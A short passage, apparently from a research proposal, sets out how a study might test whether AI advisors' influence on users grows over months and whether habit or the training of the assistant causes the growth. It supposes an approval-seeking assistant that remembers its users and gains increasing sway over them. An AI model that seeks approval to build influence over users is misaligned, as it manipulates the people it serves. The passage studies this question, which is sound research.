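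If the coefficient stayed the same for months under all these conditions, a single test at deployment would be enough for this purpose. If it rose equally with both kinds of training, habit would be the more likely cause, and training assistants differently might not prevent the rise. If it rose mainly with the assistant that sought approval and remembered its users, that would be the first direct support for Oberman's account, and anyone measuring an advisor's power would have to state how long the advice is expected to continue.
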